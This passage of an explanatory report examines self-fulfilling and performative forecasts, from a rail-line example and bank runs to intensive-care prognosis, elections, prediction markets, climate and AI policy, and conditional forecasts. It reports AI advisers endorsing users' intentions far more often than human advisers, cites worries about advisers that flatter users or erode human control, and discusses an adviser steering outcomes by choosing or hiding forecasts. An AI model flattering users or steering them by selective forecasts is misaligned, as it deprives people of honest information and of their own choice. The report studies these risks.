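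Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. In a group with many hermits, people's reactions bring the outcome back to one stable level, and the forecaster mainly has to work out that level. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, an accurate public forecast may be possible even when an accurate private one is not, because the announcement determines an outcome that was still undecided. The rail towns behave like trackers, so the adviser's main difficulty is getting them to believe the forecast.

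*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

A continuous f guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run is

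f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2

The second term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are accurate. Between 10% and 60%, the true probability is lower than the published one, so a forecast of 30% leads to a run 24.6% of the time. Between 60% and 90%, the true probability is higher, so a forecast of 80% leads to a run 82.1% of the time.

Suppose the newspaper covers a long series of identical banks, and each new forecast is the frequency of runs that followed the previous one. If the first forecast is 59%, later forecasts will fall towards 10%, but if it is 61%, they will rise towards 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% is accurate, but any deviation from it grows with each new forecast. The newspaper's first guess therefore determines whether runs become rare or common.

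Under the formula, every forecast from 10% to 100% is within 5.4 percentage points of the true probability. This should worry an auditor, because the newspaper could publish any figure in that range and seem roughly right, even though its choice could move the true chance of a run from 10% to over 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that there is only one accurate forecast if reactions dampen changes in the forecast, so that a one-point change in the published figure always moves the true probability by less than some fixed fraction of a point. If several forecasts are accurate, reactions must amplify changes in the forecast somewhere. In the rail example, raising the forecast from 59% to 60% raises the true probability by 85 points.

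### From single forecasts to trained models

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions leave the world unchanged. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues dropped that assumption and founded the field of performative prediction. They studied models that make a separate prediction for each person, such as a bank's model of which applicants will default. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and Risk(θ, D) for its average error on data D. The model's true performance is then its error on the data it helped to create:

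PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk (PR). It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produced. The bank can check stability fairly easily by collecting current data and looking for a model that fits them better. To check optimality, it would have to know how borrowers would have behaved under models it never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because their users never see data that another model would fit better. The 5% rail forecast is performatively stable.

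When data change, companies usually retrain their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if people react weakly enough. The condition is

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the training signal, and γ how sharply the error rises away from the best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth. If people react more strongly, the guarantee fails.

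Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing a model's error. If φ is the model now in use, the error of a new model θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term falls when the model fits present conditions better, which they call learning. The term in brackets falls when the model moves people towards behavior that is easier to predict, which they call steering. Suppose the rail adviser has published a 50% chance that the line will be built. Only five towns commit, so the true chance is 5% and the forecast is 45 points too high. The adviser can learn and publish 5%, or steer the towns by publishing 90%. Either change makes its forecast accurate, but only steering is likely to get the line built.

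### When no single forecast is accurate

Suppose now that each town would rather let the others pay, so town *i* commits only if the forecast is below *i*/10. A forecast of 5% brings in all ten towns and makes the true chance 90%. A forecast of 90% brings in only town 10 and makes it 5%. At least six towns commit whenever the forecast is below 50%, so

f(p) = 0.90 if p < 0.50
f(p) = 0.05 if p ≥ 0.50

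Every possible forecast for these towns is wrong by more than 40 points, so Morgenstern would have been right about them. The 1954 theorem does not apply because f is not continuous.

The function in the original example also jumps, but upwards, and it still has two accurate forecasts. If the true probability never falls as the forecast rises, there is always at least one accurate forecast, however many times the function jumps. Downward jumps can leave no accurate forecast, and they occur when many people turn against a forecast at the same point.

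A forecaster's uncertainty can smooth out such a jump. Suppose the adviser knows only that the free-riding towns switch at some forecast between 40% and 60%, with every point equally likely. The chance it should assign to the line then falls steadily from 90% to 5% as the forecast rises across that range, and equals the forecast at about 49.5%. This is the right figure given what the adviser knows, but the actual chance will be either 90% or 5%.

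Forecasters can also solve the problem by choosing at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that they can always produce calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if f jumps. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. In Perdomo's method, the forecaster makes a long series of forecasts, corrects the forecasting rule after each outcome, and then picks one of the past rules at random for each new case. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. A group of towns that will build only one railway in a generation doesn't have such a series to learn from.

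For the free-riding towns, an adviser could publish a forecast of 49.9% in about 53% of cases and 50% in the rest. The line would then go ahead about half the time, as forecast. But the company would build 90% of the lines after a forecast of 49.9% and only 5% after a forecast of 50%. Recording the two forecasts separately would reveal this gap, but Perdomo's guarantee doesn't rule it out, because it covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

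Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. In his example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. The event happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25, as large as the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of the variation.

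If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time, compared with 99% if the forecaster published 100%. Either forecast would have an average squared error of only 0.01, so checking calibration would not have shown that much better forecasts were available. Minimizing error doesn't determine which forecast to publish either, because 0% and 100% tie for the lowest error but lead to opposite outcomes.

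### Choosing among accurate forecasts

The adviser to the original ten towns still has to decide whether to publish the most likely outcome, the best outcome, or both 5% and 90%.

The likeliest outcome has to mean the likeliest if the adviser published nothing, since either figure comes true once published. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 70% chance that the towns would hang back and a 30% chance that they would talk one another into the project. Without a published forecast, the line's chance is

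0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.305

This 30.5% forecast is accurate while private but becomes false when published, because only three towns commit at that figure. An adviser that reports the more likely outcome will therefore publish 5%. The advantage is that the adviser does not impose its own view of what the towns should do, and lobbyists have less reason to pressure it. Fybish and Susnjak report a related warning from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi that people who welcome their models' influence may let their values undermine the models' credibility. But the policy is not neutral in its effects, because publishing 5% cuts the line's chance from 30.5% to 5%.

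Reporting the best outcome means publishing the 90% forecast, which is also true and gives the towns a good chance of a railway. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want a very capable forecasting system not to think about influencing the world at all. If it does, they would want it to choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. They also suggest using such a system only where exactly one forecast would be accurate and its consequences are desirable.

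Deciding what counts as best is difficult. The council in the example values a successful rail line at 100, but a bus company or a family living beside the route may value it differently. The policy may also destroy the trust it relies on. If the towns learn that the adviser picks its figures to encourage them, they may give those figures only half weight. A published 90% would then lead four towns to join, and they would have committed money to a project with a 5% chance of success.

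An adviser that reports both figures would publish "5% if fewer than six towns commit, 90% if at least six do". This is true whatever the towns decide, and it shows them that the decision is theirs. But a council still can't tell from it what its neighbours will do, so all ten may return to their earlier pessimism. They could deal with this by signing pledges that take effect only if six towns sign. Reporting both figures seems the best policy for councils that can talk to one another. It is riskier for a bank's depositors, who cannot consult one another and might panic on reading that a panic would make a run 90% likely.

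In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers will make this kind of cooperation much easier. He wants to avoid an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration that could begin once AI systems can build more capable AI systems. He imagines advisers that people trust, whose methods are reliable enough to deserve that trust, and whose reasoning other advisers and people can rely on. If such advisers concluded that the danger was real, everyone would know that everyone else had heard the same advice, and people could act on it together. In the rail example, a town could commit because it knew that its neighbours had read and believed the same forecast.

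But shared trust would make a published forecast of 5% just as self-fulfilling as one of 90%. To help the towns cooperate, the advisers would have to consider what the towns want as well as what they are likely to do. Goldhaber warns that trust would vanish if developers built advisers to promote a policy chosen in advance. He also lists reasons for doubt, including advisers that flatter their users, companies that bias the advice in their own interest, and a gradual loss of human control over decisions.

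That last worry applies even to an adviser that never publishes a false figure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change in people's behavior that a firm could cause by changing what it does. If the rail adviser has been publishing 5%, it can bring in all ten towns by publishing an inaccurate forecast of 100%, or nine if it may publish only accurate forecasts. A rule against false forecasts would take away very little of its power. Choosing between 5% and 90% is a form of rule because it largely decides whether the region gets a railway, much as Romer and Rosenthal's school board could set a budget that voters were free to reject.

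Competition between advisers may limit this power. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, two firms offering identical services have no performative power. But competition can also prevent cooperation. If five of the towns switch to a rival adviser that publishes 5%, no more than five will commit, and the first adviser's forecast of 90% becomes false. If both advisers run on the same model, they may publish the same figure, in which case the towns gain little from having two. A more direct safeguard is to require an adviser to disclose when it has found more than one forecast that would be accurate if published, so that the councils can make the choice themselves.

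### Questions to ask about a forecast

Forecasts with higher stakes deserve more checking. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating a predictive system by how strongly it influences outcomes and how serious the effects could be, then matching the level of human or technical intervention to that rating. The following questions help a user judge how strongly a forecast influences outcomes.

1. Will anyone who can affect the outcome see the forecast, or act on a decision that rests on it? If not, it isn't performative. A confidential report to one council still reaches one of the ten towns.
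2. What would those people do if the figure were 5%, 50% or 90%? The user can ask them directly, or ask the adviser to estimate the outcome in each case. For the rail line the answers are 5%, 5% and 90%, which shows at once that the published figure matters.
3. Do people tend to follow the forecast or act against it? If they follow it, several forecasts may be accurate. If they act against it, there may be none.
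4. Could a small change in the figure cause a larger change in the outcome? If so, the user should ask the adviser whether any other forecast would also come true.
5. How many of the people involved rely on this adviser, and how far do they believe it? A forecast that would be accurate if everyone believed it may be false if only half of them do.
6. Do past cases show an effect? It is not enough that high forecasts came before successes, since a good forecaster gives high figures to plans that would have succeeded anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the published forecast as one possible cause of the outcome, alongside the facts the forecaster used. It requires a record of every published forecast. It can work if the forecasts included some random variation or took only a few distinct values, such as "low" and "high". If the facts fully determined each forecast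 on a continuous scale, the method may be unable to separate the forecast's effect from theirs.

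## Evidence from medicine, elections and public policy

To show that a forecast deprived people of a good option, researchers must estimate what would have happened without the forecast. They have come closest to doing this in intensive care, because hospitals record each patient's outcome and differ widely in how readily they act on a pessimistic forecast.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

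After doctors restart a patient's heart, the patient often remains in a coma because the brain went too long without oxygen. Doctors then forecast whether the patient will recover. If the outlook is poor, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death doesn't show that the forecast was right, because the doctors had forecast that the patient would not recover even with further treatment, and nobody gave further treatment. This is an untested forecast, meaning one about an option that nobody tried, so no outcome can show it to be wrong. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* that such deaths also mislead the doctors who witness them, because doctors learn to forecast from experience and each death seems to confirm that patients of this kind do not recover.

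Guidelines now advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before predicting a patient's neurological outcome, because earlier signs are unreliable. In a North American trial from 2007 to 2009, doctors withdrew life support within about three days from 919 of the 4,265 patients who had survived their first hour in hospital, because they expected a poor neurological outcome. All 919 died. Among similar patients whose life support continued past that point, 25% survived and 16% left hospital with moderate disability at worst. If the 919 would have done equally well, about 2,300 people die each year in the United States because life support is withdrawn early. However, the comparison lacked detailed records of the patients' neurological condition. The doctors may have seen signs of damage that the matching did not account for, in which case the estimate is too high.

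A comparison with places where doctors rarely withdraw life support, such as South Korea and parts of Italy, is more informative. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn support for neurological reasons after the recommended 72 hours. They matched as many as they could with similar Korean and Italian patients who had stayed on life support. They also counted each patient's warning signs from the European guidelines, such as pupils that do not react to light.

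The pessimistic forecasts held up for patients with two or more warning signs. None of the 202 matched patients in Korea and Italy had recovered well six months later. About 15% of the Koreans and 25% of the Italians were alive, all with severe disability. Lagebrant and colleagues also matched patients with any number of signs. In that comparison, about 18% of the Korean patients and 26% of the Italian patients recovered well, all of them with fewer than two recorded signs. At most one patient recovered well among those whose doctors had withdrawn support. The researchers estimate that 17% to 18% of the withdrawal group would have recovered well with continued treatment, and another 12% to 19% would have survived with a poor outcome.

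These estimates could be too high. The withdrawal group came from trials that mostly enrolled people with heart problems, while the comparison patients came from registries covering every cause of arrest. The matching also did not account for how long each patient stayed unconscious, so some comparison patients may have woken before doctors typically withdrew support from the others, about six days after the arrest. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched all eligible patients, including those in the trials who kept life support, good outcomes were equally common in both groups, at 31% to 32%. But that comparison could easily miss a real effect, because even the upper estimate of 88 lost recoveries would be only about 3% of the trials' 2,768 eligible patients.

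In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for matching by studying patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support for at least four weeks. They followed 101 such patients at eight German hospitals, all still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. A year later, 33 had recovered well, including eight who had no symptoms at all. The researchers had excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew support earlier and nine whom they could not trace. Even if all 48 had done badly, 22% of the full group of 149 would have recovered well, so a three-day coma alone does not justify giving up hope.

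Single warning signs could also mislead. Of the 29 patients who recovered well and had their eye reflexes tested in the first week, five had shown no reflexes. But no patient with two or more unfavorable signs in the first two weeks recovered well, which agrees with the Korean and Italian results. The main danger is therefore that doctors act on an uncertain forecast as if it were firm, which they do fairly often. About 39% of the withdrawal group that Lagebrant and colleagues studied had fewer than two recorded signs. In a German cohort described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

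### How the cut-off changes the count

The number of patients who lost a real chance of recovery depends on how small a chance counts as real. Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 deaths in Pittsburgh. In 867 cases, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the study included them because doctors might have held back some treatments. Three or four specialists discussed each case, saw the brain scans, and then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

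| Chance of recovery | At least one specialist saw this chance or better | All specialists saw this chance or better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 913 deaths (64%) | 227 deaths (16%) |
| 5% | 443 deaths (31%) | 70 deaths (5%) |
| 10% | 203 deaths (14%) | 18 deaths (1%) |

At least one specialist would have kept the option of treatment open for nearly two thirds of these patients with a cut-off of 1%, and for one in seven with a cut-off of 10%. The specialists' estimates fell on both sides of the 1% cut-off in 48% of the cases, so whether a family hears that there is any hope may depend on which doctor is on duty.

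These estimates are opinions that cannot be checked against outcomes. The specialists knew that the patients had died, and they had been trained on the same kind of untested forecasts. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The specialists typically gave these patients a better than even chance, so they could recognise a hopeful case, but this does not show that their estimates for doubtful cases were right. Elmer and colleagues add that withdrawing support can be the right decision even when recovery is possible, for example if the patient would not have wanted the life likely to follow. A family can consider this only if the doctors tell them that recovery is possible.

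### Prediction models that learn from these decisions

AI models trained on hospital records inherit the problem. If a developer counts every death after withdrawal of life support as a failure to recover, the model largely learns when doctors used to stop treatment, according to Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Leaving those patients out does not solve the problem, because they are the kind of patient for whom doctors most need a forecast.

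Shen and colleagues worked with records of 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors had limited treatment or another medical crisis had intervened. For these patients, they used specialists' estimates from the Pittsburgh review. They scored each model separately on the patients with known outcomes and on its agreement with the specialists about the rest. Models that were equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for those without. In the researchers' own model, closer agreement with the specialists usually meant lower accuracy on the known outcomes. A hospital that compares models only on known outcomes would miss this trade-off. Records of public projects have a similar gap, because they contain results only for the plans that somebody tried.

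A model can also cause harm once it is in use, and routine monitoring may record the harm as an improvement. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are unpleasant, it decides to treat only those for whom a model predicts the longest survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though it would have helped them because fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

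A hypothetical example shows how the monitoring fails. Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. The model correctly predicts 60% and 40% from past records, and the hospital treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. Patients with fast-growing tumours then go untreated, and their survival rate falls from 40% to 20%.

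Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. If the example's two patient groups are equally large, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It rises only because the new policy has made the two groups' outcomes more different, but the rise can make the model look better at telling survivors from non-survivors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with two groups of patients, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment harms nobody and the hospital reserves it for those with the better outlook. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

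The opposite mistake is also possible. If a hospital uses a model to direct an effective treatment to the patients at highest risk, fewer of them die, and the model's predictions of high risk start to look wrong. If the hospital judges the model only by its AUC, it might then abandon a model that saves lives.

Checking calibration would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it changes treatment, the changes made no difference to the outcome. But a hospital that saw the gap between predicted and actual survival might retrain the model on the new data. The model would then accurately predict 20% survival, and the patients would still go without treatment, in the same position as the ten towns with their accurate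 5% forecast.

This work consists of proofs and simulations, so it shows what can happen but not how often. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers but not to others, and comparing how their patients fare. Scales, Golan and colleagues (2016) used a related design in *Improving Appropriate Neurologic Prognostication after Cardiac Arrest* to study how doctors make forecasts after cardiac arrest, so such trials are practical even where assigning patients to lose life support would be unethical.

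### Candidates whom voters expect others to reject

Voters make feasibility forecasts when they ask whether a candidate can win. In a primary election, someone may prefer one candidate but support another who seems more electable, and party officials and donors can reason the same way. In 2020 the political scientist Regina Bateson named one form of this "strategic discrimination", in which people hesitate to support a candidate because they expect others to object to the candidate's identity. In one of her survey experiments, Americans rated white men as more electable than equally qualified Black women, white women and, to a lesser degree, Black men.

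Christianne Corbett and colleagues studied the same kind of reasoning among Democratic primary voters in research published in 2022. Voters who thought women less electable were also less inclined to vote for one. This is only a correlation, and voters who dislike a candidate may cite electability as an excuse, so the researchers also ran experiments that changed the forecast. Telling voters that most Americans said they were ready for a woman president made no difference. But voters became more willing to support a woman after seeing evidence that women win as many votes as men in general elections. This is good causal evidence that a feasibility forecast can affect a choice, because the groups differed only in the information they received. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do, and voters in an actual primary hear months of competing messages.

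Published forecasts may also affect whether people vote. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes examined this in 2020, after many news organisations had begun to report each candidate's probability of winning. A win probability sounds far more decisive than a forecast of vote share. A candidate expected to get 55% of a two-party vote, with a standard error of five points, has about an 84% chance of winning. In the researchers' experiments, win probabilities made people more certain of the result than vote shares did. In a game in which voting cost money, people also voted less when the probability was lopsided. The game isolates the effect of the forecast, but it lacks the sense of duty and social pressure that bring people to real polling stations. The researchers' evidence from the 2016 presidential election is weaker, because it shows only that people who expected a decisive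 result were less likely to report voting.

An election forecast tends to make its predicted outcome less likely if mainly the leading candidate's supporters stay home, and more likely if the trailing candidate's donors give up. Both effects can happen in the same race, so knowing that people react to a forecast is not enough to tell which candidate gains.

### Prediction markets and donors

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a public forecast. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that these prices mainly influence donors, party leaders and journalists. Many of them may privately doubt a candidate but hesitate to act without knowing what the others think, and a prominent price gives them all the same signal at once. Ordinary voters seem to react much less, and Nechepurenko cites earlier research in which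 the effects of public forecasts on behavior were mixed and often overstated.

Nechepurenko proposes an index to predict which price changes will influence people. The index multiplies three quantities. One is high when a price change persists, another when traders mostly agree on its direction, and the third when no small group of traders accounts for it. The following figures come from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and show how three events in 2024 changed the price of a contract on Donald Trump's victory. One point is one percentage point of implied probability.

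| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between Biden and Trump | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Assassination attempt on Trump | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal from the race | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

By this measure, the assassination attempt produced by far the strongest signal, although the debate moved the price slightly more at first. But the index values rest partly on assumptions. Nechepurenko assumed a moderate level of trading concentration, having no figures for it, and judged the traders' agreement only qualitatively. There are also no measurements of how donors or journalists responded, so the index remains a hypothesis about influence.

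The debate shows how hard such measurements would be. The market's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to roughly 50% a day later. Donors who then lost confidence in him might have been reacting to the odds or to the debate itself. Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused their alarm.

The theory also has a blind spot for options that people have already dismissed. Let *p* be the market price and *O* the outcome, such as a candidate's support. Nechepurenko counts a price as socially consequential if

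|∂O/∂p| × σ(p) > δ

The first term measures how much a small change in the price would change the outcome, σ(p) measures how much the price fluctuates, and δ is a minimum level of influence. Suppose the market price for the ten towns' rail line stayed at 5%. The price would not fluctuate, and a small rise would not lead any town to commit, so both terms would be zero. The price would count as harmless under the formula even though it was keeping every town from committing.

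Nechepurenko also cites a comparison of platforms during the 2024 election in which the most visible market was the least accurate. If that pattern is common, people may coordinate around the best-known forecast even when a better one is available.

### Climate policies that seem unpopular

Politicians often reject a policy because they think the public would never accept it. On climate policy, the public also underestimates its own support. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but that people on average estimated support at only 37% to 43%. Their sample of about 6,000 people was representative of the country, so the misperception was very likely real.

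The effect of this misperception on policy is much less certain. People who think they are in a minority may keep quiet, and their silence may then convince others that few people agree with them. But a survey taken at one time cannot show that this happened, or that any legislature would have passed a law if people had known the true figures. Support in a survey is also weaker than support that survives a campaign about higher fuel prices. An adviser asked whether a carbon tax is feasible should therefore report measured support separately from what people believe about others' support, and not treat either as a count of votes.

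Computer models of the economy, energy use and the climate can narrow the choice of policies at an earlier stage. Researchers use them to work out pathways, which are combinations of measures that would keep warming below some limit. They have to assume how fast new technologies can spread and what kinds of social change to consider. The results leave out any pathway that breaks these assumptions, however desirable it might be.

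Critics have faulted these assumptions both for admitting one option too easily and for leaving another out. In 2016 Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters objected that many pathways relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technologies unproven at that scale. They feared this would make delaying emissions cuts look safer than it was. In 2021 Lorenz Keyßer and Manfred Lenzen objected that the pathways assumed continued economic growth and left out plans in which rich countries deliberately reduce production. Neither criticism shows that governments would have chosen differently if they had seen other pathways. Keyßer and Lenzen acknowledged that shrinking the economy faces great political obstacles. Such obstacles are a reason to report that a pathway has a low chance and explain why, since readers can't dispute a judgment about a pathway they never see.

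### Whether anyone can slow AI development

For years, many people who feared advanced AI thought it pointless to discuss slowing its development. In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in the essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that people had dismissed the option without examining it properly. Societies have held back other technologies that promised large benefits, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. Grace also questioned the claim that countries or companies are trapped in an arms race. Racing makes sense if the winner gains a great prize, but much less if the winner is likely to build something that destroys everyone.

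These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI, which offers quicker profits than human cloning and is harder to define than a cloned embryo. No one has measured how much the belief that an AI slowdown was infeasible discouraged people from working on one. The AI case is consistent with a self-fulfilling forecast, but that does not show the forecast caused the outcome.

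By late 2026 some forms of delay had become feasible. OpenAI shelved a model planned for October after it fell short in safety tests. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and the draft of one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. *Transformer*, an AI policy publication, reported on 4 December that none had become law.

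A voluntary delay does not show that a legislated pause is feasible. A few executives can decide to postpone their own company's training run and resume it whenever they like. A law needs a majority in Congress, a president willing to sign it, and officials able to enforce it against companies that object. A worldwide pause would also need other governments to take part. Whether a delay succeeds also depends on its purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. An adviser who answers "Can AI development be slowed?" with a single probability would hide these differences.

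### The case that forecasts have little influence

If decision-makers ignore forecasts, a pessimistic one can't do much harm. Leicht argues in the 2025 essay *Powerless Predictions* that decision-makers in AI policy largely do ignore them. Detailed forecasts of AI progress attracted much attention, but the organisations closest to the forecasters hardly changed their plans. Leicht thinks campaigners in 2023 and 2024 should have foreseen that commercial interests would turn governments against safety measures and that AI would become a partisan issue. They also relied on legal thresholds based on computing power, which grew less precise as the technology changed. Leicht thinks this contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

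Leicht blames a shortage of people who can turn a forecast into a political strategy. Many policy professionals also think an hour spent reacting to events is worth more than ten spent preparing for them. This plausibly explains why a long report about the future may go unused, but it is one writer's reading of a few campaigns, chosen after they had failed, and the forecasts were about the pace of technology. A feasibility forecast is much easier to act on. Someone who hears that a bill "will never pass" can drop it immediately, and probably won't record the remark as a forecast.

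Leicht's remedy would make the choice of plans depend more on forecasts. Each organisation would bet on one prediction, such as widespread job losses, and build its alliances and proposals around it. Leicht accepts that an organisation that bet wrongly might become almost useless, but expects the movement to be safe because different organisations would make different bets. That protection would weaken if the organisations all took their predictions from the same AI adviser.

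An experiment offers more direct evidence that people can like an AI adviser's advice without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average donation was £25.80 among those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another person, and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. These differences were not statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, which suggests that high trust ratings are a poor measure of an adviser's influence.

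The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The reported statistics are consistent with anything from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1 when people talked to the AI instead of deciding alone. The researchers' analysis gave only weak to moderate support to the conclusion that the advice had no effect.

The AI and human advisers may have had similar effects partly because the AI adapted to the user in conversation. When the researchers asked the AI model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the AI advisers who suggested a donation proposed £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers proposed. They endorsed the user's intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

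The result also applies more to advice about values than to advice about feasibility. Participants knew they could choose any amount from nothing to £97. The adviser could recommend an amount but could not hide the others. If a council asked it for a list of realistic transport projects, it could hide options by leaving them off.

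## Asking what would happen under each choice

The question "Will the company build the rail line?" has two accurate answers, 5% and 90%, and whichever one the adviser publishes will probably look right afterwards. The council can avoid this problem by asking for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action people might take. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, forecasts global temperatures under several scenarios of future pollution without having to predict which one governments will choose.

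A conditional question can have several accurate answers if its condition is badly chosen, and even a well-reasoned answer can make a useful action look harmful. AI systems have also done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so users should check the reasoning behind the figures.

### Blocking every path from forecast to outcome

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when a condition guarantees that an accurate forecast exists. They illustrate the problem with a simplified epidemic. If the published probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, policymakers impose social distancing and the outbreak stays small. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing and the outbreak is large. With F as the published forecast,

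P(large outbreak) = 0 if F > 0.50
P(large outbreak) = 1 if F ≤ 0.50

Any forecast that gives only one figure is therefore wrong. But the forecaster can publish two figures, a 100% chance of a large outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Policymakers choose distancing because it has the lower figure, and the outbreak stays small, as forecast. The forecast would also have been right if they had ignored it and done nothing.

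This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only by changing whether policymakers impose distancing. Once that is known, the published forecast carries no further information about the number of cases. In symbols, with A for the action and Y for the outcome,

P(Y | A, after publishing F) = P(Y | A)

Boeken and colleagues state the general result using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If fixing the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome, there is exactly one accurate conditional forecast, whatever probabilities go with the arrows. If a path stays open, there is no accurate forecast for some set of probabilities consistent with the diagram. Accurate forecasts may still exist in a particular case, as they do for the rail line, but we can't tell from the diagram alone.

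A path can stay open in two ways. The simpler one is that the forecast also affects the outcome directly. For example, an alarming forecast might persuade people to stay at home whether or not the government orders them to, so the forecaster would have to include people's voluntary behavior in the condition.

The other way involves a hidden cause shared by the action and the outcome. Suppose officials order distancing either because the forecast is alarming or because hospitals have privately reported a dangerous new variant. If they order it after a reassuring forecast, hospitals probably reported the variant, and more cases will follow than if they had ordered it after an alarming one. Boeken and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that there is no such hidden cause, which users have to check for themselves.

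Some Covid-19 forecasters instead avoided the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead, before new restrictions could change the numbers. Short-range forecasts would not help with a railway, which takes years to build.

Later events can test a conditional forecast only for the choice that was made. If policymakers impose distancing, the forecast of what would happen without it remains untested, so a forecaster can more easily misreport it.

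### Choosing a condition for the rail line

A council would naturally ask what happens if it commits its own money and what happens if it doesn't. The other nine towns also read the forecast, so it can still affect the outcome in both cases. Suppose town 4's council asks, and the other towns see whether it has committed and respond to the figure for that case. If that figure is 90%, eight of them commit and the line has a 90% chance with or without town 4. If it is 5%, none of them commit and the chance is 5%. Either figure would be accurate in each case, so the adviser can choose among four accurate pairs.

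| If town 4 commits | If town 4 does not commit | What town 4 would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | Its money makes the line possible |
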